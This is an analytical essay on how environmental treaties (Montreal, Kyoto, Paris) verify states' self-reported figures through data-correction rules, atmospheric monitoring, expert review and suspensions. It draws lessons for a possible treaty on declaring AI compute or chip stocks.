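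A treaty could instead apply upward corrections retroactively and use downward ones only to correct the record. That would remove the reward for a low first figure, but it would also punish states for admitting errors, so some would keep quiet. The one-sided rule is better if the treaty body has inspectors or shipping records that would expose a false figure anyway. If errors come to light only when states admit them, the more forgiving ozone rule may produce the more accurate register.

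Decision VI/5 deals much less well with late reporting. It would have stopped Jordan but not Bahrain or Malta, whose 1991 figures were first reports that arrived late. A state expecting an unwelcome number could therefore gain by waiting. The parties did make temporary Article 5 status expire after two years without proper data, or after up to four if the country had asked for help with its statistics. But a state classified as above the per-person limit had no deadline for submitting figures that showed it was below.

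The parties cancelled contributions still outstanding for the years in which a country now counted as an Article 5 party. Bahrain, which had paid nothing, therefore no longer owed anything for those years. Malta had paid in full, but the decision has no provision for refunds.

The same decision reduced what countries could gain from being reclassified. It "urged" reclassified countries not to ask the fund to pay for their national programmes, except where their first classification had been based on incomplete data and proved wrong. This probably did more to remove the temptation than the rule on corrections did, because most of the $636 million was for national programmes. The exception is harder to defend, because a country that had never filed complete data could end up with a better claim on the fund than one that had promptly reported a high figure and then reduced its consumption.

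### How automatic it was

Even in the early 1990s, a country's per-person figure did not settle its status by itself. Bahrain and Malta needed a decision of the parties to change tiers, although the data left little room for argument. The limit also applied only to countries that the parties had agreed to classify as developing, so a low figure did not help any other country. The parties listed 130 developing countries at their first meeting and added Turkey at their third. When the question of a definition came up in 1992, they recorded in *Decision IV/7* a recommendation to adopt no criteria and to consider each application individually. Georgia, Moldova, South Africa, Kyrgyzstan, Armenia and Turkmenistan later applied.

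The arrangement makes some sense, because eligibility depends on history and bargaining that no formula captures, while a number can settle whether a state has crossed a threshold. But if a compute treaty copied it, states could argue about the list instead of the threshold. The United States or China could protect an ally by disputing whether the tiers applied to that ally.

The consumption test lapsed on 1 January 1999 and was not replaced, so a fall in consumption could no longer bring a country into Article 5. South Korea and Singapore, both above the per-person limit in 1993, are still Article 5 parties today, even though they have grown rich. The countries that left Article 5 did so at their own request. The Ozone Secretariat's list of *Decisions on definitions and classification* records requests from Slovenia (2000), Malta (2004), Cyprus (2005), Romania (2007) and Croatia (2013).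 Malta had won its Article 5 status in 1993 with late data. All five countries joined the European Union between 2004 and 2013 and had to meet its stricter ozone rules in any case, so they had little to gain from keeping Article 5's lighter obligations.

### When a higher figure pays

Once a country was in the lighter tier, it could benefit from reporting high consumption. Article 5 set the starting point for its later cuts at its average consumption in 1995–97 or at 0.3 kg per person, whichever was lower. Each extra tonne reported for those years therefore meant a larger allowance later, until the country reached the per-person limit, where the incentive reversed.

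The treaty's newer rules on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) have no such ceiling. HFCs replaced CFCs and do not destroy ozone, but they warm the climate, and the parties agreed in 2016 to phase them down. Most developing countries have a baseline equal to their average HFC consumption in 2020–22 plus 65 percent of an older baseline for HCFCs, an intermediate generation of chemicals. They may consume up to the full baseline through 2028, 90 percent of it from 2029 and 20 percent from 2045. A country that raises its reported consumption for 2020–22 therefore permanently raises its limits.

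Six countries asked to revise their HFC figures at the autumn 2025 meeting of the Montreal Protocol's Implementation Committee, a group of ten states that reviews compliance (*Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure*, 2025). Five wanted higher figures. Morocco asked for a baseline 42 percent higher, explaining that its customs codes had not separated individual HFCs, and the committee backed the request after Morocco supplied invoices. Somalia asked to raise its 2022 consumption figure by 172 percent but sent a single verification report, which the committee found insufficient. Brazil asked to lower its 2022 figure by 12 percent, or 10.3 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, because companies had not used some of their licences. Since the baseline averages three years, the change reduced Brazil's yearly allowance by about 3.4 million tonnes. The committee accepted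 this correction, which was easy to believe because it went against Brazil's own interest.

Armenia, the hardest case, sought a 56 percent increase based on a survey of HFC users. Its representative estimated that 90 percent of purchases had gone through two online marketplaces in Russia. Armenia shares a customs territory with Russia and does not monitor trade between them. One marketplace could trace only seven tonnes over about six years, and the other provided no data. Armenia had also submitted invoices from one importer for some 33 tonnes. Several committee members sympathised but feared setting a precedent for other countries in customs unions, and the committee suggested an independent verification that could not be ready before 2027. A state in a free-trade area could have the same trouble counting chips.

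The committee gave more weight to documents than to how modest a request was. A state must explain why its old figure is wrong and why the new one is right, and support this with licences, customs papers or surveys. This test is much better than the one Jordan faced in 1991, and it would work well for AI chips, which come from a few manufacturers and are sold with invoices. The parties adopted the approved changes in Decision XXXVII/9, and the Ozone Secretariat's record of recommendations lists Kiribati, the Marshall Islands and Nauru among the other successful applicants.

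Mali reported HFC consumption for 2024 of 1.77 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, more than four times its baseline. When the Secretariat asked why, Mali replied that it had understood its baseline figures to be provisional, and later confirmed that it wanted to revise them. Mali may well be right, since it had not required import permits for HFCs in the baseline years and a later survey supported the higher level. But a country that has just exceeded its limit also has the strongest reason to claim that the limit was too low. If an AI treaty limited each state to a percentage of its first declared stock, states would have a reason to inflate that declaration, whereas sorting them into tiers by declared stock would encourage them to under-report.

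### Reports that count against the state

States do report figures that count against them. By 31 October 2025, 194 of the treaty's 198 parties had reported for 2024, compared with a reporting rate of 36 percent in the first round of the European Union's data-centre database. The Secretariat identified 16 possible breaches from the parties' own data. Israel reported 4.33 tonnes of HCFCs against a limit of 1.60 and cited the needs of its defence and health sectors during the war. Zambia attributed its excess to a typing error, but the new data it filed also exceeded the limit.

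These admissions usually lead to a plan for returning to compliance, often with help from the fund, so the consequences are mild. They can be more serious, as in North Korea's case. North Korea reported consuming 58.03 tonnes of HCFCs in 2021 against a commitment of 58.00, and told the Secretariat it had made a calculation error. The committee noted that the country could still correct the figure under Decision VI/5, which the parties had adopted more than thirty years earlier, but North Korea never filed the correction. For 2023 it reported 57.76 tonnes against a commitment of 33.20. The committee recommended suspending all HCFC trade with North Korea, based largely on the country's own declarations.

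### CFC-11 in the air

Such cases show that states report some breaches, but not what the reports leave out. Atmospheric measurements can reveal undeclared emissions, because everyone's emissions mix in the air.

Reported production of CFC-11 had been close to zero since 2006, and the treaty banned it worldwide from 2010. After that, emissions should have come only from the "bank", the stock inside old foam and equipment, and the gas's concentration should have fallen faster as the bank emptied. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that the decline had slowed instead. Three measurement systems at remote sites showed the concentration falling by 2.1 parts per trillion a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 1.0 between mid-2015 and mid-2017. Using a simple model of the atmosphere, the paper estimated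 that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, from 54,000 in 2002–12 to 67,000 in 2014–16.

Changes in the upper atmosphere could also have slowed the decline, and more detailed simulations suggested that the true increase might be as little as half that size, but these changes could not explain all of it. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened by 50 percent, which pointed to new emissions in the north. On Mauna Loa in Hawaii, autumn air with more CFC-11 also contained more of other industrial gases from eastern Asia, a correlation that was absent before 2013. Old foam was a poor explanation, since the bank would have had to leak twice as fast as 15 years earlier. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was producing CFC-11 without reporting it.

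The paper, submitted in November 2017, appeared in May 2018, about five years after the rise began. Part of that delay is unavoidable, because researchers need several years of data to tell a lasting change from a fluctuation in the weather. A state could do a great deal of AI training in five years.

Finding the source took another year. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used stations in South Korea and Japan close enough to catch individual plumes of pollution, and traced the plumes back with wind models. Eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, roughly half of the global increase, mostly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The study could not identify the industry responsible, as the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*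 acknowledged, but investigators on the ground had already done so. UN Environment reported in June 2018 that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and the *New York Times* had pointed to eight factories in China.

### China's response

China investigated the findings while disputing them. Reuters (2018) reported in August that the environment ministry was sending inspectors to foam makers nationwide and asking local authorities to do their own checks. *Potential ozone-depleting substances found during company inspections* (Hou, 2018) reported that within a month officials had visited more than 1,100 companies and found suspect materials at several. A Chinese embassy wrote, in a letter quoted in the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Illegal CFC-11 production*, that a check of 19 foam companies had found CFC-11 at one and left six under investigation. Officials had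 also uncovered two illegal producers.

Yet in May 2019 a centre under the ministry called significant consumption of CFC-11 in China "impossible" (Hou, *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used*, 2019). It based this partly on comparing the foam industry's output with its use of legal chemicals. The ministry's spokesman also said that earlier investigations had found no large-scale illegal use (Caixin Global, *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence*, 2019). That is weak evidence, since illegal producers would have hidden from those investigations as well.

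China told the parties, in a document published by the Ozone Secretariat, that by September 2019 it had trained 370 local enforcement officers and developed two standards for testing foam. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2019) reported that delegates at that autumn's meeting disagreed over whether to pursue accountability for the illegal production or concentrate on improving the treaty's institutions. The parties have since adopted several decisions on wider atmospheric monitoring.

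Exposure by outsiders, together with enforcement, brought the emissions back down roughly six years after they began to rise. *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), from NOAA, the American agency that runs one of the two monitoring networks, put global emissions in 2019 at 52,000 tonnes, back to the level of 2008–12. Eastern China accounted for about 60 percent of the fall.

The evidence fits companies that hid production from their own authorities. None of these studies shows that Chinese officials knew the national figure was false when they reported it, so the episode is weaker evidence of deliberate lying by governments than it may seem. The declaration was still incomplete, and a government that relies on companies' figures can leave smuggled chips out of its declaration in the same way.

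The measurements also could not provide a figure to replace the declared one. They recorded gas that had escaped, while the treaty limits production, and much of the new CFC-11 was probably still locked in foam. NOAA estimated that unreported production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the bank. That eightfold range is enough to prove a violation but too wide to show whether a state is above or below a limit. The method is also far too coarse for small countries. The 5,000-tonne margin of error on the global increase is about 46 times Malta's whole allowance under the 0.3 kg test, so nobody could have used atmospheric measurements to check Malta's 1991 report.

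Chip factories' shipment totals could be used to check states' compute declarations, much as atmospheric measurements are used to check reported figures for ozone-depleting chemicals. If states declared fewer chips in total than the factories had shipped, the gap would show that chips were missing from the declarations, but not which state had left them out.

### HFC-23

Exposure has worked less well for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as an unwanted by-product when factories make the refrigerant HCFC-22. China reported destroying or avoiding 45 percent of its HFC-23 emissions in 2015, 93 percent in 2016 and 98 percent in 2017. India ordered its producers to incinerate the gas in October 2016. If the reports were right, global emissions should have dropped to 2,400 tonnes in 2017. In *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, Stanley, Say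 and colleagues (2020) used measurements from five remote stations to estimate that emissions that year were 12,500 tonnes higher. In 2018 they reached 15,900 tonnes, the highest on record at the time.

The extra gas emitted between 2015 and 2017 had the warming effect of about 309 million tonnes of CO2, roughly a year of Spain's emissions. Stanley and colleagues thought China had likely missed its target, though they could not rule out large unreported production of HCFC-22. The reporting error, whatever its cause, concerned what known factories did with a by-product, which is more like a false account of what declared chips were running than a hidden data centre.

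The gap remained four years later. Adam, Western and colleagues (2024), in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, estimated 2021 emissions at 15,500 tonnes, while countries' reports added up to 2,800. Even under generous assumptions about emissions from other industrial processes and reactions in the air, 10,900 tonnes remained unexplained. Emissions from eastern China alone exceeded the reported figure for the whole country by 3,500 tonnes in 2021 and 4,300 in 2022.

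That accounts for only about a third of the discrepancy. The monitoring networks cannot locate most of the rest because their stations are too far from India and Russia to measure emissions there. India, which has several HCFC-22 plants, reported zero HFC-23 emissions from them in both 2021 and 2022.

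## Kyoto Protocol inventories and their expert review teams

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which capped the greenhouse-gas emissions of industrial countries, let expert review teams overrule the figures that states reported. Nobody had that power under the Montreal Protocol. The teams, made up of specialists nominated by governments, reviewed every capped country's report each year and could replace a figure that was missing or wrong. A state whose reporting fell short could also lose the right to trade emission allowances.

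The Protocol was adopted under the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Annex I of the Convention lists the industrial countries, including the formerly communist states of Europe. Each Annex I party that had joined the Protocol had to submit an emissions inventory every year, and by 2008 there were 39 such parties, counting the European Community. Developing countries had no such annual duty. The United States never ratified the Protocol, so it filed inventories only under the Convention. Like the ozone treaty, Kyoto had two classes of state, but it assigned them by list, so a state's reported figures could not change its class.

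Most states with emissions caps had to keep their average emissions in 2008–12 at or below a set percentage of their emissions in a base year, usually 1990. A state therefore gained by reporting high emissions for the base year and low emissions afterwards. The ozone treaty's HFC baselines create the same incentive.

### How a state builds an inventory

For each kind of source, a state multiplies two numbers:

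emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data measure the scale of an activity that produces emissions, such as the tonnes of coal that power stations burned or the number of cattle on farms. The emission factor is the amount of gas that each unit releases. If power stations burn 10 million tonnes of coal and each tonne releases 2.4 tonnes of CO2, they emit 24 million tonnes. The state converts other gases into the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect and adds everything up. Estimates of the compute used in a training run use the utilisation rate in much the same way as the emission factor.

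If the errors in the two numbers are independent, the percentage uncertainty of their product is roughly the square root of the sum of their squared percentage uncertainties. If a cattle count is uncertain by 5 percent and an emission factor by 40 percent, the result is uncertain by about 40 percent, so a better census would hardly help. CO2 from burning fuel is among the most accurately known quantities because states keep records of fuel. Since fuel dominates most inventories, the uncertainty of a national total is usually between 3 and 8 percent (Pulles 2016, *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?*, Greenhouse Gas Management Institute).

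States had to report these uncertainties, but the test for compliance did not include them. A state whose reported total exceeded its cap was in breach even if the excess was far smaller than the margin of error.

### One inventory's route through review

An inventory for 2010 was due on 15 April 2012, more than 15 months after the year ended. UNFCCC staff first checked that the submission was complete, then ran a largely automated comparison to find odd jumps between years and figures out of line with other countries'. The expert review team then reviewed the inventory.

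Each team had six roles: a generalist and one specialist each for energy, industry, agriculture, land use and waste. Two of the members led the team. In a country visit, six experts, one for each role, spent a working week with the officials who had compiled the inventory. In a centralised review, about twelve experts met in Bonn and covered three to five countries in a week. About a fifth of reviews were country visits. A third type, in which experts worked from their own desks, was rare. Reviewers served as individuals rather than delegates, and nobody reviewed their own country.

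The review then followed a fixed timetable, set out in guidance that the parties adopted in 2005. The dates below are the latest possible for 2010 emissions.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| State files its inventory | – | 15 April 2012 |
| Team sends the state a list of problems | 25 weeks | 7 October 2012 |
| State replies and may revise its figures | 6 weeks | 18 November 2012 |
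| Team sends a draft report, with any replacement figures | 8 weeks | 13 January 2013 |
| State comments, and accepts or rejects those figures | 4 weeks | 10 February 2013 |

The final report came more than two years after the emissions it described. The delay did little harm because emissions change slowly, but a chip count that old would be badly out of date.

A state could mark data as confidential, but it still had to give the reviewers enough access to judge whether it had followed the rules. Reviewers had to keep this data secret even after they left the team. An AI treaty would need something similar, because companies will not want rivals to see where their chips are.

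Most disputes ended within the six weeks that states had to reply. The process was first fully tested in 2007, when teams reviewed the reports that fixed each state's cap. The UNFCCC's *Status of submission and review of the initial reports* (2008) lists 37 completed reviews and 35 published review reports. Only two of those published reports, on Greece and Canada, left a serious problem unresolved. The other states had corrected their figures or explained them well enough to satisfy the team.

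### Replacing a figure

If the state's reply did not resolve the problem, the team could calculate an adjustment under Article 5.2 of the Protocol, replacing the state's figure with its own estimate. It could do this only if the figure was missing or the state had not followed the agreed methods. Poor documentation was enough to start the procedure, since reviewers cannot assess a number without knowing where it came from.

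The team had to follow a set order of methods. It first tried the simplest standard method with default emission factors. If that was impossible, it extrapolated from the state's own earlier figures, either directly or using a related statistic such as population. The last two options were to estimate emissions of one gas from those of another and to use an average from similar countries. Under the guidance, teams were also not supposed to search for national data that the state had failed to provide.

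The team then multiplied its estimate by a conservativeness factor, chosen so that the correction would work against the state. The factor raised emissions in 2008–12 and lowered them in the base year, and it grew with the uncertainty of the quantity:

| Uncertainty | Factor for the base year | Factor for 2008–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Over 10% to 30% | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| Over 30% to 50% | 0.89 | 1.12 |
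| Over 50% to 100% | 0.82 | 1.21 |
| Over 100% | 0.73 | 1.37 |

Suppose a state has 2 million cattle and reports that each one belches 80 kg of methane a year, but cannot document the 80 kg figure. Its total for cattle is 160,000 tonnes of methane, or 3.36 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent at the conversion rate of 21 that the Protocol then used. The review team accepts the count of cattle, so it replaces only the emission factor. If the default is 100 kg, the team multiplies it by 1.12, the conservativeness factor for methane from livestock digestion, and gets 112 kg. The total for cattle rises by 1.34 million tonnes to 4.70 million. About 0.84 million tonnes of the increase comes from using the default and 0.50 million from the conservativeness factor.

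If the same doubt arose about the base year, the team would multiply 100 kg by 0.89 and get 89 kg. That is higher than the state's own figure of 80 kg and would give the state a larger allowance. The team would therefore leave the reported figure alone, because adjustments could only count against the state.

The penalty was fairly mild, however. The factors come from the 25th and 75th percentiles of the range of plausible values, so the true figure for a year in 2008–12 still had about a one-in-four chance of being higher than the adjusted one. A state that knew its cattle emitted 130 kg each would have done better to file nothing and accept 112. The guidance let teams depart from the standard factor when they thought the result too lenient, but they first had to suspect that the true figure was unusually high. The same weakness would matter for compute, where a state with an exceptionally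 large hidden stock would gain most from a reviewer's cautious estimate.

An adjustment to the base year became permanent once the state's cap was fixed. For later years, a state could replace the adjusted figure with a better one of its own until it filed its 2012 inventory, if a review team accepted it. The ozone treaty's Decision VI/5 is stricter, because a corrected figure cannot change a state's classification for that year. The Kyoto rule gave states a reason to keep improving their data after reviewers had adjusted it. Disagreements between a state and its reviewers went to the Protocol's Compliance Committee.

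Review teams seldom calculated adjustments. They did so in only a few cases in the 2007 reviews, and the UNFCCC reported that the work took so long that it threatened the deadlines. The prospect of an adjustment probably improved inventories more than the adjustments themselves did, because a state could avoid an unfavourable number by supplying a better one within six weeks.

### The numbers that put trading at risk

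The Protocol let capped states buy and sell allowances, and earn or buy credits from projects that cut emissions in other countries. To take part, a state needed a fixed cap, a working registry of its allowances, and a national system (the offices, staff and procedures that produce the inventory). It also had to keep filing inventories that met the rules. A state became eligible automatically 16 months after filing its initial report, unless the Compliance Committee's enforcement branch objected. Thirty parties had qualified this way by mid-May 2008.

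Decision 15/CMP.1, printed in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2006), defines when an inventory was bad enough to fail the test. Any one of these was sufficient:

- The state filed its inventory more than six weeks late.
- It left out a source that had made up at least 7 percent of its emissions in the latest reviewed inventory to include that source.
- Adjustments raised its total for any single year by more than 7 percent.
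- The yearly percentages added by adjustments came to more than 20 when summed over the period.
- Reviewers adjusted the same major source, worth at least 2 percent of emissions, three years running. A state could escape this rule if it had asked for help before 2008 and was receiving it.

If the state with the undocumented cattle emits 30 million tonnes in total, the adjustment adds 4.5 percent, which is below the 7 percent limit. If the state repeated the mistake every year, the adjustments would sum to 22.4 by the fifth year, above the limit of 20. It would break the last rule sooner, in the third year, because cattle make up 11 percent of its emissions. Together the rules allow an occasional large error and a run of small ones, but do not let a state leave a known problem unfixed.

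Crossing one of these thresholds opened a case before the ten members of the enforcement branch, and the state kept its eligibility until they decided otherwise. An AI treaty could use the same procedure to move states between tiers. This would be slower than automatic reclassification, but no state could veto a case, and the panel could dismiss one that rested on a typing error.

### Greece, 2008

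A case began when a review team listed a "question of implementation" in its final report. The team could do so only if a problem involved a mandatory rule, affected the state's commitments, and remained unresolved after the state had its chances to correct it. For lesser faults, the team gave advice in the report.

The first such question concerned Greece. Reviewers visited Athens in April 2007, while responsibility for preparing the inventory was moving from an outside contractor to the environment ministry. They could not establish who was in charge of what or how the contractor's knowledge would reach the new staff, and they were unable to meet the people taking over. By the beginning of 2008 the ministry had handed part of the work to another contractor, which raised the same doubts.

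The UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008) describes what followed. The committee received the question on 31 December 2007, and on 22 January the enforcement branch voted unanimously to take the case. The branch called four outside experts, two of them from the team that had reviewed Greece, and held a hearing on 4 and 5 March. Greece described its new arrangements, and the branch acknowledged progress. But the branch noted that Greece had filed its inventory of 2005 emissions on 23 November 2007, more than seven months late. It also still doubted that the system would keep working after another change of staff.

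On 6 March the branch found by consensus that Greece was not in compliance. Greece made a further submission and filed its next inventory on time. The branch replied that one punctual inventory did not prove that the system worked. On 17 April it confirmed the finding by eight votes to one, gave Greece three months to submit a plan and barred it from the trading mechanisms. Greece could still issue credits for emission-cutting projects on its own territory if an international committee oversaw the checks.

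Greece submitted its plan in July. In October the branch judged it insufficient and asked for another. Reviewers returned to examine the new system, and on 13 November 2008 the branch restored Greece's right to trade, about seven months after withdrawing it.

The Kyoto Protocol's enforcement branch punished Greece because it could not be confident that Greece would keep producing reliable emissions figures, although it never found that a figure was false. This standard is demanding, and sensible for annual declarations, since a correct figure may be luck if nobody can explain how the state arrived at it. Reviewers under an AI treaty could likewise test whether a ministry can collect and check companies' chip records before they dispute the total.

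The branch also acted fairly quickly. It decided within four months of receiving the question, after a hearing and two rounds of written argument, though by then a full year had passed since the reviewers' visit.

The branch dropped its case against Canada. Canada did not have a proper registry for its allowances when reviewers published their report in April 2008, but it had fixed this by the hearing in June.

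### The suspensions that followed

The branch suspended five more states by the end of 2011.

| State | Suspended | Restored | Duration | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | April 2008 | November 2008 | 7 months | National system |
| Croatia | November 2009 | February 2012 | 26 months | Calculation of its cap |
| Bulgaria | June 2010 | February 2011 | 7 months | National system |
| Romania | August 2011 | July 2012 | 11 months | National system |
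| Ukraine | October 2011 | March 2012 | 5 months | National system |
| Lithuania | December 2011 | October 2012 | 10 months | National system |

Reviewers found that the national systems of Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania, like that of Greece, could not reliably produce complete and well-documented inventories. Each state regained its rights after showing that it had fixed its system.

Croatia's case concerned 3.5 million tonnes that it had openly added to its base-year emissions, arguing that power stations elsewhere in Yugoslavia had supplied part of its electricity in 1990. The parties to the parent treaty had allowed the addition, but the branch ruled that it did not count under the Protocol. Because Croatia's cap was 95 percent of its base-year emissions, the addition would have raised its allowance by about 16.6 million tonnes over five years. Croatia appealed to the full meeting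 of the parties, withdrew the appeal in 2011 and recovered its rights once it accepted the lower figure.

Five of the six suspensions concerned the system that produced the numbers, one concerned an openly disputed number, and none concerned a figure that a state had falsified. Perhaps states with emissions caps did not cheat, or perhaps reviewers could notice a missing procedure much more easily than a false entry supported by good paperwork. The six cases fit either explanation.

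The penalty worked where trading was valuable. Emissions in the formerly communist states had collapsed after 1990, which left Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania with spare allowances to sell, so each month of suspension could cost them sales. States that didn't plan to buy or sell allowances had less to lose, and a state that wanted to avoid its cap could leave, as Canada did when it gave notice in December 2011. An AI treaty would therefore need to tie its penalty to something that states with a lot of compute want, such as access to new chips.

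### Whether review improved the figures

Pulles tested whether years of review had changed the inventories. He compared the figures each state gave for its 2008 emissions in five successive submissions, from 2010 to 2014. If review corrected serious errors, the later figures should differ clearly from the earlier ones.

The emissions figures that states reported hardly changed over successive reviews. Leaving out land use, most changes were between 0.03 and 3 percent, and increases were about as common as decreases. Nearly all fell within the uncertainty that the states themselves had reported, so nobody could show that the later figures were more accurate. The exception was land use, where Australia, Austria, Denmark, Germany and Switzerland each switched between reporting that their land released greenhouse gases and reporting that it absorbed them. Successive review teams accepted both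 answers. Pulles suspected that the methods for that sector were unclear or that experts read them differently.

Pulles surveyed about 200 reviewers and staff, and from 46 replies he estimated that a country visit took about 150 working days in total and a centralised review about 83 for each country. The whole system took about 4,000 working days a year, a quarter of them from UNFCCC staff. He compared the review process to cracking a nut with a sledgehammer and proposed that reviewers ignore any issue smaller than a third or a half of the uncertainty range.

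His figures support a narrower conclusion than that comparison suggests. The study begins when most national systems were well established, so it would miss any large improvement from earlier reviews. It also cannot measure errors that states avoided because they expected a review, and Pulles credits review with better documentation, greater confidence and some deterrence of cheating. The 4,000 working days amount to only about 18 people working full-time, a small effort for checking some 40 national inventories.

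The balance between increases and decreases is more revealing, because corrections would have raised the figures on balance if reviewers had been uncovering deliberate underreporting. They did not, so either there was little underreporting or this kind of review could not find it. The second explanation is plausible, because the teams checked whether a state had followed the agreed methods and did not compare its figures with independent measurements. The HFC-23 studies show that such measurements can reveal large gaps between reported and actual emissions, though the largest known gaps in those studies involved countries without a Kyoto cap.

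Small changes also matter more when compliance depends on a fixed threshold. Pulles points out that if a state's total is within the margin of error of its cap, chance may decide whether it complies, and no expert can settle the question. He found no such case in 2008–12. Such cases could be common under a treaty with compute tiers, because states would have a strong incentive to build to just below a threshold.

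Finding enough reviewers was constantly difficult. Governments nominated the experts but did not always free them from their ordinary work, so some experts declined invitations. Others served on several reviews in 2007, while experts from some countries served on none. In 2008 the Compliance Committee warned that the lack of experts and inconsistency between teams could seriously compromise the system. The successor regime under the Paris Agreement has a lighter routine. The UNFCCC's *Status of submission and review of reports under the Kyoto Protocol* (2025) lists only simplified reviews for that year's inventories.

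### Technical reviewers with political work

The Protocol assigned review teams to assess reports, the facilitative branch of the Compliance Committee to help states that were struggling, and the enforcement branch to impose consequences. In practice, the review teams did much of the helping. The legal scholar Anna Huggins criticised this in *Transnational Environmental Law* in 2015. She argued that small groups of technical experts had taken on diplomatic tasks without the procedural safeguards that bound the facilitative branch, which put the consistency of the process in doubt. She argued that the teams should keep to technical work.

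The rules required review teams to advise states on how to correct their problems, and a problem that a state corrected in time never reached the committee. A team therefore had to decide whether a state's promise or partial repair was good enough. If one team accepted a promise that another would have rejected, one state could receive a quiet recommendation while another with the same fault faced a public hearing. The enforcement branch recognized this risk. In the Greek case it asked its experts whether different teams applied the same methods, and it later raised the issue with the full committee. But half of those experts had taken part in the review that Greece was contesting.

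But the facilitative branch was not ready to take over. In October 2008, during the first year of the caps, its members were still discussing how to carry out their duty to give advice and early warning. By contrast, a reviewer who already knew the inventory could tell a ministry what to fix within weeks.

The teams' independence from the states' bargaining is the stronger argument for them. In the ozone treaty's early disputes, the parties themselves voted on which countries belonged in which class. Under Kyoto, a state's allies could not vote to remove a problem from a review report, and reviewers who found a problem could cite written rules. The reviewers could not punish a state themselves, because only a separate body that heard the state's side could impose the suspension.

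Huggins is right about the review teams' discretion, but stopping reviewers from giving advice would be a poor remedy. A treaty body could instead publish every problem a team raised and why the team accepted the state's answer, so that other states could see whether teams were treating similar cases alike. For compute declarations, some of those reasons would have to stay confidential, and a second team could check them in private.

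## Paris Agreement reports and the capacity of poorer states

About 40 industrial parties submitted annual greenhouse-gas inventories under the Kyoto Protocol. The Paris Agreement of 2015 calls for almost every state to submit a biennial transparency report, with a greenhouse-gas inventory and an account of progress towards its nationally determined contribution, the climate target it chose for itself. The first reports were due by 31 December 2024 and the second are due by 31 December 2026. *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026), from the American climate-policy institute C2ES, describes the change as a move to standard reporting requirements for all countries, with flexibility for developing ones. The parties must review the rules by 2028.

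A compute treaty that sorts states into tiers would also need a figure from every state, because the treaty body can't assign a tier to a state that hasn't counted its chips. The Paris reports are useful evidence of how many states can produce such a figure. A state's obligations under the Paris Agreement don't depend on what its report contains, so a missing report is more likely to reflect a lack of staff or data than an attempt to hide something.

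### Who has filed

Only 88 parties filed by the deadline, and another 22 filed in the following nine months, according to the UNFCCC's *BTR review newsletter* (2025). The UNFCCC does not sort reports by national income, but it does keep a separate count for the least developed countries (a UN category for the poorest states) and the small island developing states. The figures below are for 10 July 2026 and come from the compliance committee's meeting record, the UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026).

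| Group | Parties | Had filed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least developed countries and small island states | 75 | 28 | 37% |
| All other parties | 119 | 105 | 88% |

The second row mixes rich and middle-income countries. According to the UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026), 91 developing countries had filed by 5 June 2026, 27 of them from the first row. The other 64 are among the 105 second-row countries that had filed. The remaining 41 or so are industrial countries, and they make up nearly all the industrial countries in the row, so almost all of the 14 second-row states with reports outstanding must be developing countries. Regional figures for September 2025 show the same gap, as 97 percent of the Western European and other states had filed, compared with 38 percent of African states.

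Industrial countries are again reporting first in the second round. By 20 May 2026, the UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* page listed inventories from 38 parties, all industrial countries except Kazakhstan, but no complete second reports. Most of the 38 have filed an inventory every April for years.

### Permission to report less

The reporting rules are in an annex to Decision 18/CMA.1 of December 2018, the UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support*. They let "those developing country Parties that need it in the light of their capacities" follow lighter versions of certain requirements. Each state decides for itself whether it needs them, but it must name the requirement, briefly explain what capacity it lacks, and estimate when that capacity will improve.

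The concessions are specific, and many are small. A state normally has to identify the "key categories" that together make up 95 percent of its emissions and use better estimation methods for them. A state that uses the flexibility can stop at 85 percent. It can discuss uncertainty in words if it lacks the data to calculate it. It can also leave out slightly larger sources. A country that emits 40 million tonnes a year may normally omit a source below 20,000 tonnes, provided that its omissions total less than 40,000 tonnes. Flexibility doubles both limits, so the missing sources come to less than 0.2 percent of the country's emissions.

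A treaty could copy most of these provisions for compute without much harm, except the one on the age of the data. The latest year in an inventory may normally be up to two years before the filing, or three with flexibility. If a state's stock of chips doubled every year, a three-year-old figure would be an eighth of its current stock.

Reviewers may not question a state's choice to use flexibility, its account of what it lacks or its timetable for improvement. The decision does not explain this ban separately, but it requires reviews to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive" and to respect national sovereignty. To find that a ministry could have done better, foreign experts would have to judge its budget and priorities, and the paragraph containing the ban also forbids them to make political judgements. The ban was probably also one of the concessions that got developing countries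 to accept common rules.

The annex doesn't define which countries are "developing" either. This has been a problem for the compliance committee with reports on climate finance, which only developed countries must file. Some members would rely on how a country describes itself in its transparency report, and others on a list attached to the 1992 climate convention. The ozone treaty, by contrast, had an agreed list of developing countries.

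The least developed countries and small island states have much more latitude. They may submit any of the information "at their discretion", and the compliance committee does not treat a missing report from one of them as a breach. This makes sense for Kiribati, but the small island group also includes Singapore, a rich country and one of Asia's main data-centre hubs. Singapore's inclusion does little damage in a climate treaty, but a compute treaty that used the same list would excuse a state whose reports would be very important.

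### What a review can conclude

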